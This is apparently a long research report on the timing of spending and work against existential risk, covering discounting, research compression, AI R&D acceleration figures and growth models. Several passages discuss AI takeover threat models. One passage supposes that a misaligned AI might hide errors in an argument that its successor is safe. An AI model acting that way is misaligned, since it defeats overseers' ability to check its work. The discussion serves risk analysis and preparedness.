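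The field could not usefully spend hundreds of billions of dollars soon. *Safety Spending at Scale* identifies the supply of trained researchers as the main limit on useful spending below about $10 billion a year, which is around 0.03% of US GDP. With each life valued at $10 million and a discount rate of 7%, the benefit to Americans alone would cover the expense of spending $10 billion a year if each year's spending lowered the chance of extinction ten years later by about 1 in 170,000.

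## Is work on a future risk worth more now or later?

If trained researchers are scarce, funders can't hire more until someone teaches them, so teaching is worth most long before a danger arrives. Other work is worth more when the danger is close. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) sets out the main considerations on both sides.

The case for waiting rests on what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that a different risk mattered more, that regulation would have worked better, or that companies would have done the same research anyway. Ord thinks that, for such reasons, specific research done decades early could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

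Several kinds of work are worth more early. If a field is heading toward the wrong problem, redirecting it sooner wastes less effort. People who build skills and well-run organizations early can use them for longer. Early work can also lead to more work later. Ord suggests that an hour spent recruiting could lead to a hundred hours of later work, whereas money in the stock market takes two or three decades to double. Growth from recruiting levels off once the most interested people have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or collapse.

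Some research also has to happen in sequence. If a solution requires five discoveries that each take two years and build on the one before, it takes ten years however many people work on it. Ord is least certain about this consideration because the business examples he knows of involve delays of at most a couple of years, which would not justify starting decades ahead.

Ord concluded that people should spend the following decade mostly on setting the field's direction and growing it, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, earns academic respect or gives a new movement something concrete to offer.

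His advice assumed that human-level AI was probably 25 to 35 years away. The case for growth is much weaker over shorter periods. The effective altruism community has supplied much of the work on existential risk, and Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts its historical growth at 10% to 25% a year. A group growing at 25% a year triples in five years. In 25 years it would become 265 times as large, if it could keep growing that long.

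### Dangers that may come early

Uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive is another reason to do specific research now. If it comes in five years, only people who are already working can help make it safe, whereas if it comes in 40, many people who are now children will have time to help too. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) uses two models to compare work aimed at these cases.

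Both models assume that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Suppose solving it could take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. Every tenfold increase in total work within that range then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. One more researcher-year adds about 0.11 points if the total would otherwise be 100, but 0.011 points if it would be 1,000. The value of extra work is therefore inversely proportional to the total work people will have done by the time they need a solution.

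Cotton-Barratt's first model compares the direct value of a little extra work on AI that arrives within 20 years with the value of work on AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now:

value of early-case work ÷ value of late-case work = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (total work in the late case ÷ total work in the early case)

Relevance measures how well today's work will fit the problem people eventually face. The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that work on the early case was 1.5 times as relevant, and that the late case would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so an hour spent on the less likely early case was worth about three times as much as an hour spent on the late one.

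The second model assumes that work attracts more work. If someone adds 1% to all the work done so far on a problem, the total stays 1% higher from then on. The comparison therefore depends on how much work people have already done on each case rather than how long the field has to grow. The median estimate was that the late case had received three times as much work as the early one, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66. On this model, work on the late case is worth about one and a half times as much as work on the early case.

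Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two. The individual estimates varied too much for the models to show whether early-case or late-case work is more valuable. In the first model, combining the estimates least favorable to early-case work makes late-case work eight times as valuable, while combining the most favorable ones makes early-case work 150 times as valuable. The probabilities of early and late arrival have also changed since 2015. If they are now equal, and nothing else has changed, early-case work is 15 times as valuable in the first model and 3 times as valuable in the second. But far more people now work on AI that may come soon, which reduces the advantage of early-case work.

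Researchers may also avoid the early case to protect their reputations, which is a less respectable reason. Cotton-Barratt points out that someone who works for 20 years on a danger with a 1% chance of arriving in that time will probably look foolish afterward, even if working on it was the right decision.

### When money should wait

Money keeps its value better than specific research does, because its owner can decide later which risk to spend it on. It can also earn a return in the meantime. Waiting does more good if the return exceeds the yearly fall in what a unit of money can achieve plus the yearly chance of losing the fund:

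effect of waiting *t* years, relative to spending now = *e*^((return − decline − chance of loss) × *t*)

If the fund earns 5% a year while the good that each dollar can do falls by 8% a year, waiting ten years leaves the fund with 74% of its original effect. A 2% yearly chance that the fund is stolen, seized or taken over by people with other goals reduces this to 61%. If the decline were 2% and the chance of loss 1%, waiting would increase the effect by 22%.

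Philip Trammell, co-author of *Existential Risk and Growth*, has made the best-known case for waiting. Market returns partly compensate lenders for their impatience, and a patient donor receives that compensation without being impatient. If ρ is 1.5%, as Nordhaus has it, η is 1 and growth is 2%, the Ramsey rule gives a return of 3.5%. Each dollar does 2% less good every year because the recipients are getting richer, which leaves the patient donor a gain of 1.5% a year. After a century, the money would do 4.5 times as much good as it would now.

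Small risks to the fund can remove most of this gain. A 0.1% yearly chance of extinction and a 1% yearly chance of losing the money would together reduce the factor from 4.5 to 1.5. If the yearly chance of losing the money were 2%, waiting would be worse than giving now.

The best time to give also depends on what other donors do. Trammell treats the timing of donations as a game between funders who differ in patience. In the simplest versions, impatient funders pay for everything at first, while patient ones spend nothing and take over later. A patient funder who gave early would partly replace money that others would otherwise have given.

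### Is the present unusually influential?

Trammell's argument is weaker if the best opportunities to reduce existential risk exist only now. The philosopher William MacAskill questioned whether they do in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*. He measured a period's influence by how much good an extra unit of resources could do if people spent it directly at that time.

He argues that if humanity might last for millions of centuries, any particular century is very unlikely to be the most influential, so it would take extraordinary evidence to show that ours is. He also argues that people's understanding of how to affect the future has improved for centuries. Somebody in 1600 who wanted to prevent human extinction could not have known about nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. People in 2100 may see our efforts as similarly misdirected, and would have used the money better.

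Ord replied that we should not treat all centuries as equally likely to be decisive. Extinction, or a regime that nobody can ever remove, can happen only once and would leave later people with little or no influence, so early centuries are more likely to be decisive than late ones. The size of the difference depends on when we start counting. One standard rule for an event that has not happened in *n* periods puts its chance in the next period at 1 in *n* + 2. Counting the 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens* gives about 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 10 million if every century of a billion-year future were equally likely. If we start in 1945, when people first had weapons that might destroy civilization, less than one century has passed and the rule gives a chance of roughly one in three. Because the starting point changes the result so much, any estimate has to rest mainly on evidence about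 particular technologies. Andreas Mogensen also criticized both of MacAskill's arguments and found his definition of influence ambiguous.

Donors can avoid part of this dispute because a fund with a 2% yearly chance of loss has only a 13% chance of lasting a century. Its managers need to know whether the next few decades will offer better opportunities than this year, and a more influential century in the distant future is of little use to them. MacAskill now expects that important decisions may come soon. In a February 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he described his current work as preparing for human-level AI that could arrive within a few years.

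### A model of AI safety spending

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) calculated how fast funders should spend if their only aim is to make advanced AI go well. In their model, a single funder starts with $4 billion and divides its spending between safety research and influence over AI developers. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first, including new donations, and by 8.5% eventually. Doubling yearly spending makes research grow only 23% faster and influence 15% faster. Influence also loses half its value in about three years as other companies and lobbyists enter the field.

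The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. The first improvements in preparedness hardly help, later ones help a great deal, and the last ones add little. The model chooses the spending schedule that gives the highest overall chance of success, given a probability for each possible arrival year and a 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes and unforeseen events. The best average spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the fund, were roughly:

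| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Funders were spending at most 3% a year at the time. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raised the model's measure of success by 39% in the most favorable case and by less than 2% when AI was hard to make safe and likely to come late.

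A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AI is likely to come by 2030, but slower if it is likely to come later. Because of the S-shaped curve, small sums achieve little on a hard problem. A funder with decades to spare should therefore save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, but a funder with eight years doesn't have time to save that much.

In an earlier model by Michael Dickens, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended spending rate never exceeded 5% a year, even if AI was coming soon. The difference shows how much the results depend on the inputs. Cook and Corlouer's model has about 40 inputs, and Cook admits thinking about some of them for only five minutes. They worry most that their model mostly leaves out research by people outside the funder's control, because the spending schedule hardly matters if those people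 will solve the problem anyway.

The model also calculates the benefit of a warning shortly before AI arrives. Being able to spend 10% of the fund in six months after such a warning raises the measure of success by 36%. That figure is unreliable because it depends on the unit in which spending is measured. The model uses different exponents for diminishing returns before and after the warning. With an exponent of 0.3 before and 0.5 after, $1 billion buys the same progress in both periods if spending is measured in billions, but four times as much after the warning if it is measured in millions.

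Cook and Corlouer estimated that the whole effective altruism community had $32.3 billion, including $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy 18 days after they published. A fund can disappear much faster than a 1% or 2% yearly chance of loss suggests.

Forecasts of AI have also moved toward the left-hand column of the table. In October 2022 the median forecast on Metaculus for general AI was 2040, but more recent forecasts have been around 2030. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated the gain from adjusting spending to such a change. Funders who were almost certain of a middling date would gain 40% by adjusting their spending after learning that AI would probably come soon. Those who made the opposite correction would gain 20%. In a later comment, Cook guessed that money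 will probably be useless after superintelligence arrives, and favored giving more aggressively for that reason.

### Saving for the intelligence explosion

MacAskill has recently argued the opposite. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and Tom Davidson discuss whether large donors should keep most of their money until AI systems are rapidly improving AI. They think investments could plausibly grow tenfold to a hundredfold by then. Money could also buy much more useful work, because a foundation could run thousands of AI researchers without recruiting and training people. They think the case for waiting is weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worries that giving money away well may require years of practical experience that no amount of AI labor can replace.

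Carol N (2026) reports in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that a draft by MacAskill suggests a large donor might give away 5% of its budget by the end of 2029. Her own figure is 30% to 50%. One of her reasons is that other donors already own shares in AI companies. Suppose a donor can give $1 billion this year, which would be half of all philanthropic funding. If AI shares rise tenfold, the donor will have $10 billion, but others may then be giving $1 trillion a year. The donor's share of funding would fall from 50% to 1%.

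This matters as much as Carol N says only if a donor's effect depends on its share of total funding, which is close to Cotton-Barratt's assumption that extra work loses value in proportion to the total. If AI labor opens up large new projects, later money could achieve more than its share implies. But a lot of new money does seem to be coming. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) cites an estimate that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. *We need unhobbled donors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that this money will arrive slowly and unevenly, and argues that smaller donors should start neglected projects before it does.

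Carol N also argues that new organizations need years to find out what works and earn trust, so money given now creates better opportunities for later donors. MacAskill partly agrees, and says the best option will often be spending that helps people give more effectively at the crucial time. In a comment on her post, Denkenberger says some preparations take a long time, such as pilot factories and experiments with growing food under nuclear-winter conditions. He thinks these should be done well before advanced AI arrives, because he expects the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to rise as it approaches.

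The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz rejects saving altogether. He argues that if AI goes badly, the donor will be dead or powerless, and if it goes well, money will be plentiful and the most important decisions will already have been made. Carol N traces part of this disagreement to MacAskill's view that futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value. A donor who mainly wants to improve those futures has more reason to save than one who mainly wants humanity to survive.

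### Learning before acting

Waiting can also be worthwhile because people learn. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that a planner who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to do anything irreversible than a planner who does not. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until the information arrives.

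Suppose a government can license a technology that nobody will be able to withdraw. It would bring $10 billion in the first year. After that, it has a 90% chance of bringing another $100 billion and a 10% chance of doing $800 billion of damage. Licensing it now is worth $20 billion on average, which looks better than banning it. But if a year of research would reveal which outcome to expect, the government could wait, lose the first $10 billion, and license the technology only if it is safe. Waiting is then worth $90 billion on average. If the research would reveal nothing, or if people can learn only by using the technology, waiting loses $10 billion and gains nothing.

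With protective measures, the same reasoning can favor acting early, because delay may be irreversible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new kind of pathogen will threaten $50 billion of damage in ten years. A defense would cost $5 billion, but only a team that starts training now, for $1 billion, could build it in time. Paying for everything today costs $6 billion and prevents $5 billion of damage on average, so it fails a cost-benefit test. Training the team now and building the defense only if the threat proves real is worth $3.5 billion more on average than doing nothing, even though there is a 90% chance that nobody will need the team.

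In many decisions, both acting and waiting have irreversible effects. The economist Charles Kolstad pointed out in the 1990s that greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, but a power company also cannot recover the money it has spent on cleaner plants. The prospect of learning more is therefore a reason to delay both the spending and the emissions. For existential risks, the irreversible effects of waiting matter more, because society can recover from wasting $1 billion but not from extinction.

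Waiting for more information is useful only if it arrives in time to act on. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that people are unlikely to find out when AI will transform the world until it is about to do so. By then, only the bluntest responses will be possible. A government that postpones its preparations until experts agree on a date therefore gives up options and gets little information in return.

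### Planning without a date

Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the speed of scientific progress. His median date for it is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it will take between 3 and 100 years. In August 2026 he told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. Even forecasters known for expecting AI soon are very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, puts the chance that AI will match top human experts at nearly all mental work at 28% during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later still. By his estimates, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

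How should people divide their effort between early and late arrival? Suppose returns diminish as in Cotton-Barratt's models and Kokotajlo is right that there is a 63% chance of arrival by January 2033. If nobody else will ever join the field, the best plan is to put 63% of present effort into early arrival and 37% into late arrival. But people who join later can help only if AI comes late, and they make present work on that case less valuable. Work that enlarges the field has the opposite effect:

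| Work that newcomers add if AI comes late | Late-case work produced by each unit of effort now | Best share of present effort for early arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 unit | 63% |
| As much as all present effort | 1 unit | 100% |
| As much as all present effort | 3 units | 84% |
| As much as all present effort | 10 units | 69% |

The case for working now on late arrival therefore depends mainly on projects that grow. Ord's examples include founding research fields, training students and building organizations. Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities, now has more than 10,000 members.

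Slow projects also lose less value from the possibility of early AI than people may expect. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord sees a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Work on early AI is neglected, which is another reason to prefer quicker projects, but Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should still choose it about half the time. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for early AI, and that specialists in AI risk may do too little work that would have its effect later.

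Researchers and funders may need to divide their effort differently between early and late scenarios. Forethought compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a very early, fast transition is more likely to leave a few people with extreme power. Researchers who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore need to lower it by about 1.5 points in 2027 to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately probably can achieve this larger reduction. Funders probably can't, because new projects could not absorb tens of billions of dollars so quickly. For work on improving the future if humanity keeps control, Forethought favors scenarios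 more than ten years away, in which it thinks a takeover is less likely.

A commenter on the EA Forum version of *Broad timelines* still thinks that most people should focus on the possibility that AI arrives early. They see a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, and argue that work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. That depends on the kind of work. A researcher trained for an emergency in 2028 will still be useful in 2035, but a policy written around today's president, leading companies and chip supply may not be.

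## What changes when decades of research are compressed into a few years?

Even if we knew exactly when AI would match human researchers, we would still need to know how fast the world would change afterward. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that once AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires, a century of technological progress at the average pace of the last hundred years would probably take less than a decade.

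If the years from 1925 to 2025 were squeezed into ten years, about three months would pass between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that the administration would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had only 24 hours to decide.

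### Where the century comes from

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, and AI labor grows far faster. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, running a model of a given ability became roughly ten times cheaper each year, and the computing power available for running models grew about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI workers of the same ability to grow 25-fold each year.

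Rapid growth in AI labor makes little difference to total research effort while AI contributes only a small part of it. But if AI's contribution had already matched that of all human researchers, and AI labor then grew 25-fold in a year, total research effort would grow 13-fold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a slowdown in the trends. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing once AI reaches parity with humans, and AI labor then grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the following decade. In their aggressive scenario, AI labor keeps growing 25-fold a year.

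Ten million times as much effort would not produce ten million times as much progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work and the easiest discoveries come first. A formula from growth economics includes both effects:

growth rate of technology = α × *S*^0.75 × *A*^(−2.4)

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology, and α is a constant. With the exponent of 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only 32 times as fast. Because of the other exponent, the same percentage growth takes much more effort each time the level of technology doubles. Sustaining ten times the usual pace for a decade would require about 600 times as much research effort by the end. The conservative scenario provides ten million times as much, enough for over 300 years of progress.

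### The limits set by slow experiments

That calculation treats thinking as the only input to research, but drug trials take time and laboratories need physical equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a case in which labor accounts for 70% of the inputs to research and the physical inputs do not grow. The required increase in AI labor then rises to about 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of the increase in the conservative scenario.

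This correction may be too small, because the formula allows extra thinking to make up for missing equipment without limit. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss an alternative suggested by Trammell. As the number of AI researchers grows, they finish the work that can be done in parallel, and progress increasingly depends on experiments that must be done one after another. Ten million times as much research effort then speeds up progress only 13-fold. If effort grew at a steady rate, progress would reach that speed only at the end of the decade and would average about seven times the usual pace. That would give roughly 70 years of progress in the decade, and fewer if discoveries also became harder to make. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the case for a full century of progress is no longer clear under this model.

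They still think a century is more likely than not. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing better experiments, and simulations could replace some physical tests. They also point out that average progress can be fast even if some fields barely advance. For example, mathematics and computational biology could advance quickly while drug development and particle physics lag.

That last point supports the forecast but is bad news for safety. A "century" of average progress could include several centuries of progress in designing pathogens on a computer but only 15 years in testing vaccines on people.

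### Dangers and protections speed up by different amounts

Suppose a danger is 20 years away at the usual pace of progress, and a countermeasure takes eight years to develop. People can wait 12 years before starting. If technology speeds up the danger by a factor *a* and the countermeasure by a factor *b*, the time they can afford to wait becomes:

slack = 20/*a* − 8/*b*

| Speed-up of the danger | Speed-up of the countermeasure | Danger arrives in | Countermeasure takes | Slack |
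|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| 10 times | 10 times | 2 years | 0.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 10 times | 4 times | 2 years | 2 years | None |
| 10 times | 2 times | 2 years | 4 years | 2 years too late |
| 2 times | 10 times | 10 years | 0.8 years | 9.2 years |

The countermeasure is ready in time only if the danger speeds up no more than 2.5 times as much as the countermeasure does, since 20 divided by 8 is 2.5. In the fourth row, people could complete only half of the countermeasure in the two years before the danger arrives. They would have to do the other half, four years of work at the usual pace, before the acceleration began.

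Even an equal speed-up leaves less room for mistakes. A lawsuit that delayed the countermeasure by two years would have used a sixth of the original slack, but if only 1.2 years remained, the countermeasure would come too late. If people and institutions also sped up tenfold, the lawsuit would take ten weeks and still use a sixth of the slack. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people and institutions will not speed up that much, and that faster technology therefore has the same effect as slower people. They compare this to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

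A countermeasure might speed up so little because additional AI labor would not shorten trials, construction or official approval. If these take half of the eight years and thinking takes the other half, AI that did all the thinking instantly would still leave a four-year wait.

The management scholars Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool identified a related problem in 1989, when they asked why companies cannot quickly copy a rival's strengths. They found that doing the same work in less time takes more resources, an effect they called "time compression diseconomies". One of their examples is a business student, who will not learn as much in one year as in two even if the school doubles everything else. The exponent of 0.75 in the growth formula implies a similar effect. If 100 researchers need eight years for a project, finishing it in four would take about 250 researchers, and finishing it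 in ten months would take more than 2,000. Total researcher-years rise by 26% in the first case and more than double in the second.

If AI labor is cheap, society can easily afford to pay double. Steps that money cannot shorten are a greater difficulty, and many of these are in government. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice may have contributed to the delay. If technology moved ten times as fast, 15 days would bring as much change as five months do now, and a four-year presidential term would bring as much as 40 years do.

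Legislators also have to find out what is happening before they can respond. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before they have good evidence may choose ineffective measures, but waiting may leave people unprotected. Compression makes this dilemma worse if the evidence comes from watching how people use a system for a year and developers replace the system before the year is over.

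### How fast AI research is speeding up now

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

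The estimate covers tasks with clear answers, and outsiders cannot fully check it. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

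A doubling is much less than the tenfold acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, and it concerns one company instead of technology as a whole. It would still leave much less time to start preparing. If a danger from AI came in ten years instead of 20, and the eight-year countermeasure did not speed up at all, people would have to start it within two years instead of 12.

Whether the acceleration will sustain itself is a separate question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue even if developers added no more researchers or computing power. In their rough calculation, this requires each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from the gains engineers report that the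 figure has been about 9% since coding agents came into use. They add that it has been rising and could soon pass 15%. The 9% estimate is compatible with METR's findings, because progress can double in speed while still depending on more chips and more people.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves some parts of the work and the rest then limits progress. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model. If AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only twice as efficient, and further progress depends on the other process. They expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster. Much safety research is harder to check. Engineers can time a program in seconds, but they have no comparably simple test of whether a model would behave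 well if it could escape human control.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives figures on how uneven the automation is. In October 2026, its agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cautions that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs and serves finished models, according to EconoTimes's *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

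Gaps this wide change what people spend their time on. If a researcher divided the week equally between these two tasks and had to do by hand whatever the agents failed at, writing serving code would make up 78% of the remaining work. OpenAI had warned in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that the tasks hardest to automate would become the main bottlenecks. Research judgment may be one of them, since staff still complained about the agents' judgment in November. But the division of work between people and agents is changing. Staff credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, and said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

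Other sciences seem to be at an earlier stage. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. If AI research continues to speed up more than biology or medicine, dangers from AI itself will approach faster than protections that depend on those fields.

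### What can be left to later AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that making sure superintelligence shares human goals is not the only problem that needs solving in advance. They disagree with many people who expect superintelligence to deal with humanity's other dangers, and their reasons help sort preparations into those that can wait and those that cannot.

Some dangers will arrive before the AI that could help people deal with them. For example, AI that can help a terrorist design a pathogen may exist before any AI that people could trust to organize the defense. AI takeover is the clearest case, because people cannot rely on an aligned superintelligence to prevent the failure to build one.

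In other cases, the help would arrive in time to recommend a solution but too late for anyone to adopt it. Agreements to share power are easiest to reach while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two rival countries each value a share of future resources at the square root of its size. Half of the resources is then worth 0.71 to each country, and a gamble for all of them is worth its probability of winning. Both will agree to split the resources as long as neither thinks its chance of winning is above 71%. Once one country is 90% sure of winning, sharing is no longer in its interest by its own estimate, so even good advice would not give it a reason to share.

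Early decisions can also set precedents that are hard to undo, and reforming a slow institution takes years even with a good plan. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to start developing legal frameworks now for digital beings and property claims in space.

People can also influence when superintelligent help arrives, how good it is and who gets it. A government that bans its officials from using advanced AI may lack good advice when it needs it most, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest removing such obstacles in advance. They also propose spreading data centers and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no one group controls all the help.

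By the same reasoning, a problem can wait if it will arise only after trustworthy superintelligence exists, nobody can gain a permanent advantage in the meantime, and solving it mostly takes thought. The detailed laws of a settlement around another star could wait, but the rules for who may claim the star probably could not, because a country that had already sent machines there would have little reason to accept them.

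### Will AI make later safety work cheap?

There is a strong case for waiting to start any work that consists mostly of thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the price of running a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens (word fragments) in less than three years. If prices keep falling tenfold a year, an analysis that takes $1 million of AI labor today will cost $1,000 in three years, and better models may succeed where today's would fail. OpenAI similarly argues for automating research on the grounds that an automated AI researcher can also work on safety.

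AI could add an enormous amount of research labor. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety, and AI adds the equivalent of another 99,000 for the last six months before a danger arrives. With the exponent of 0.75, the field would move 32 times as fast and make 16 years of ordinary progress in those six months. The AI labor would therefore contribute more than someone who had spent the preceding decade on the same questions.

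That result assumes developers devote all of this labor to safety. If they gave safety 1% of it and used the rest to build stronger models, AI would only about double the size of the safety field, and researchers would make ten months of progress in the six months. OpenAI says it cannot assume safety research will keep pace with capabilities. The benefit of AI labor therefore depends partly on decisions that companies and governments make beforehand, including whether to slow development at that point.

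People also have to be able to trust the work. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, 2026. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Mathematicians have an agreed standard for a correct proof, and many of these results came with versions that a computer could check. An AI's argument that its successor is safe would be harder to verify, and if the AI were misaligned, it might have a reason to hide errors in it.

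Cheap AI labor therefore reduces the value of some kinds of early work much more than others. A team that expects a lot of AI help in three years gains little from hiring people to write literature reviews or computer code that a model will soon produce in an afternoon. It gains much more from starting a three-year trial of protective equipment, because the results will be ready for the AI to analyze. If the team waits for the AI before starting the trial, the analysis will cost almost nothing, but the data will still take three years to collect.

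## Does faster technological progress make an existential catastrophe more or less likely?

Faster progress leaves people less time to prepare for dangerous technologies, but it can also shorten the period in which those technologies threaten them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, argued in a 2019 draft that the second effect can matter more. He suggested that humanity may be in a time of perils because it can already destroy itself but is not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In that case, faster growth would raise the danger at first but improve the chance of survival in the long run. In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), he explained that if people get rich sooner, they will also start to value life more highly sooner and shift resources to safety earlier.

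Trammell and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the model in 2024 and revised the paper again in December 2025. They conclude that speeding up all technology together usually lowers cumulative risk or leaves it unchanged.

### Adding up risk by technology level

In the simplest version, nobody does anything about the danger. The yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology, *A*, which rises without limit. We would normally find cumulative risk by adding up the hazard year by year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add it up over levels of technology instead:

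cumulative risk = ∫ *h*(*A*) d*t* = ∫ *h*(*A*) ÷ *Ȧ* d*A*

Here *Ȧ* is the speed of progress, or the yearly increase in *A*. Dividing by *Ȧ* gives the time the world spends at each level of technology. Moving faster through one range of levels therefore reduces the risk from that range without changing the risk from any other.

Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year for the next 50 years and 0.3% a year for the 50 years after that, and the world is then safe. The cumulative hazard is 0.2, which gives an 82% chance of survival. If faster technological progress shortened only the first period, to 25 years, that chance would rise to 84%. The hazard thirty years from now would be 0.3% a year instead of 0.1%, even though the acceleration had improved the overall chance of survival.

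If the hazard never approaches zero, cumulative risk is infinite and a catastrophe is eventually certain. A temporary acceleration in technological progress cannot change that, but a permanent one sometimes can. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year now and falls in inverse proportion to the level of technology. If technology rises each year by a fixed amount equal to 1% of today's level, cumulative risk grows without limit. If technology instead compounds at 1% a year, cumulative risk comes to 0.1 and the chance of survival is 90%.

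The world also has to stay ahead of its original schedule. If technology jumped ahead by ten years and then stood still until the original schedule caught up, people would spend those ten years at the higher level of technology instead of passing through the lower ones. Cumulative risk would rise if the higher level were more dangerous.

This version, unlike the second, gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. Someone who thinks technology has made the world more dangerous so far would have to speed up technological progress and merely hope that the trend reverses.

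### Why richer societies buy more safety

In the second version, *A* is the most that people could consume, and a planner decides what share of it, *x*, they actually do consume. The rest pays for safety, either through spending on things like pandemic detection or through bans on profitable but risky production methods:

consumption *C* = *Ax*

hazard *h* = *h̄* × *A*^α × *x*^β

The constant *h̄* sets the scale of the hazard. The exponent α measures how fast the hazard rises with technology, and β measures how fast it falls as people give up consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set α at 1 and β at 2 in their simulation. If technology doubles and people still consume the same share *x* of what they could, the hazard doubles. If they keep their old standard of living and put the whole gain into safety, *x* halves. That divides the doubled hazard by four, leaving it at half its old level.

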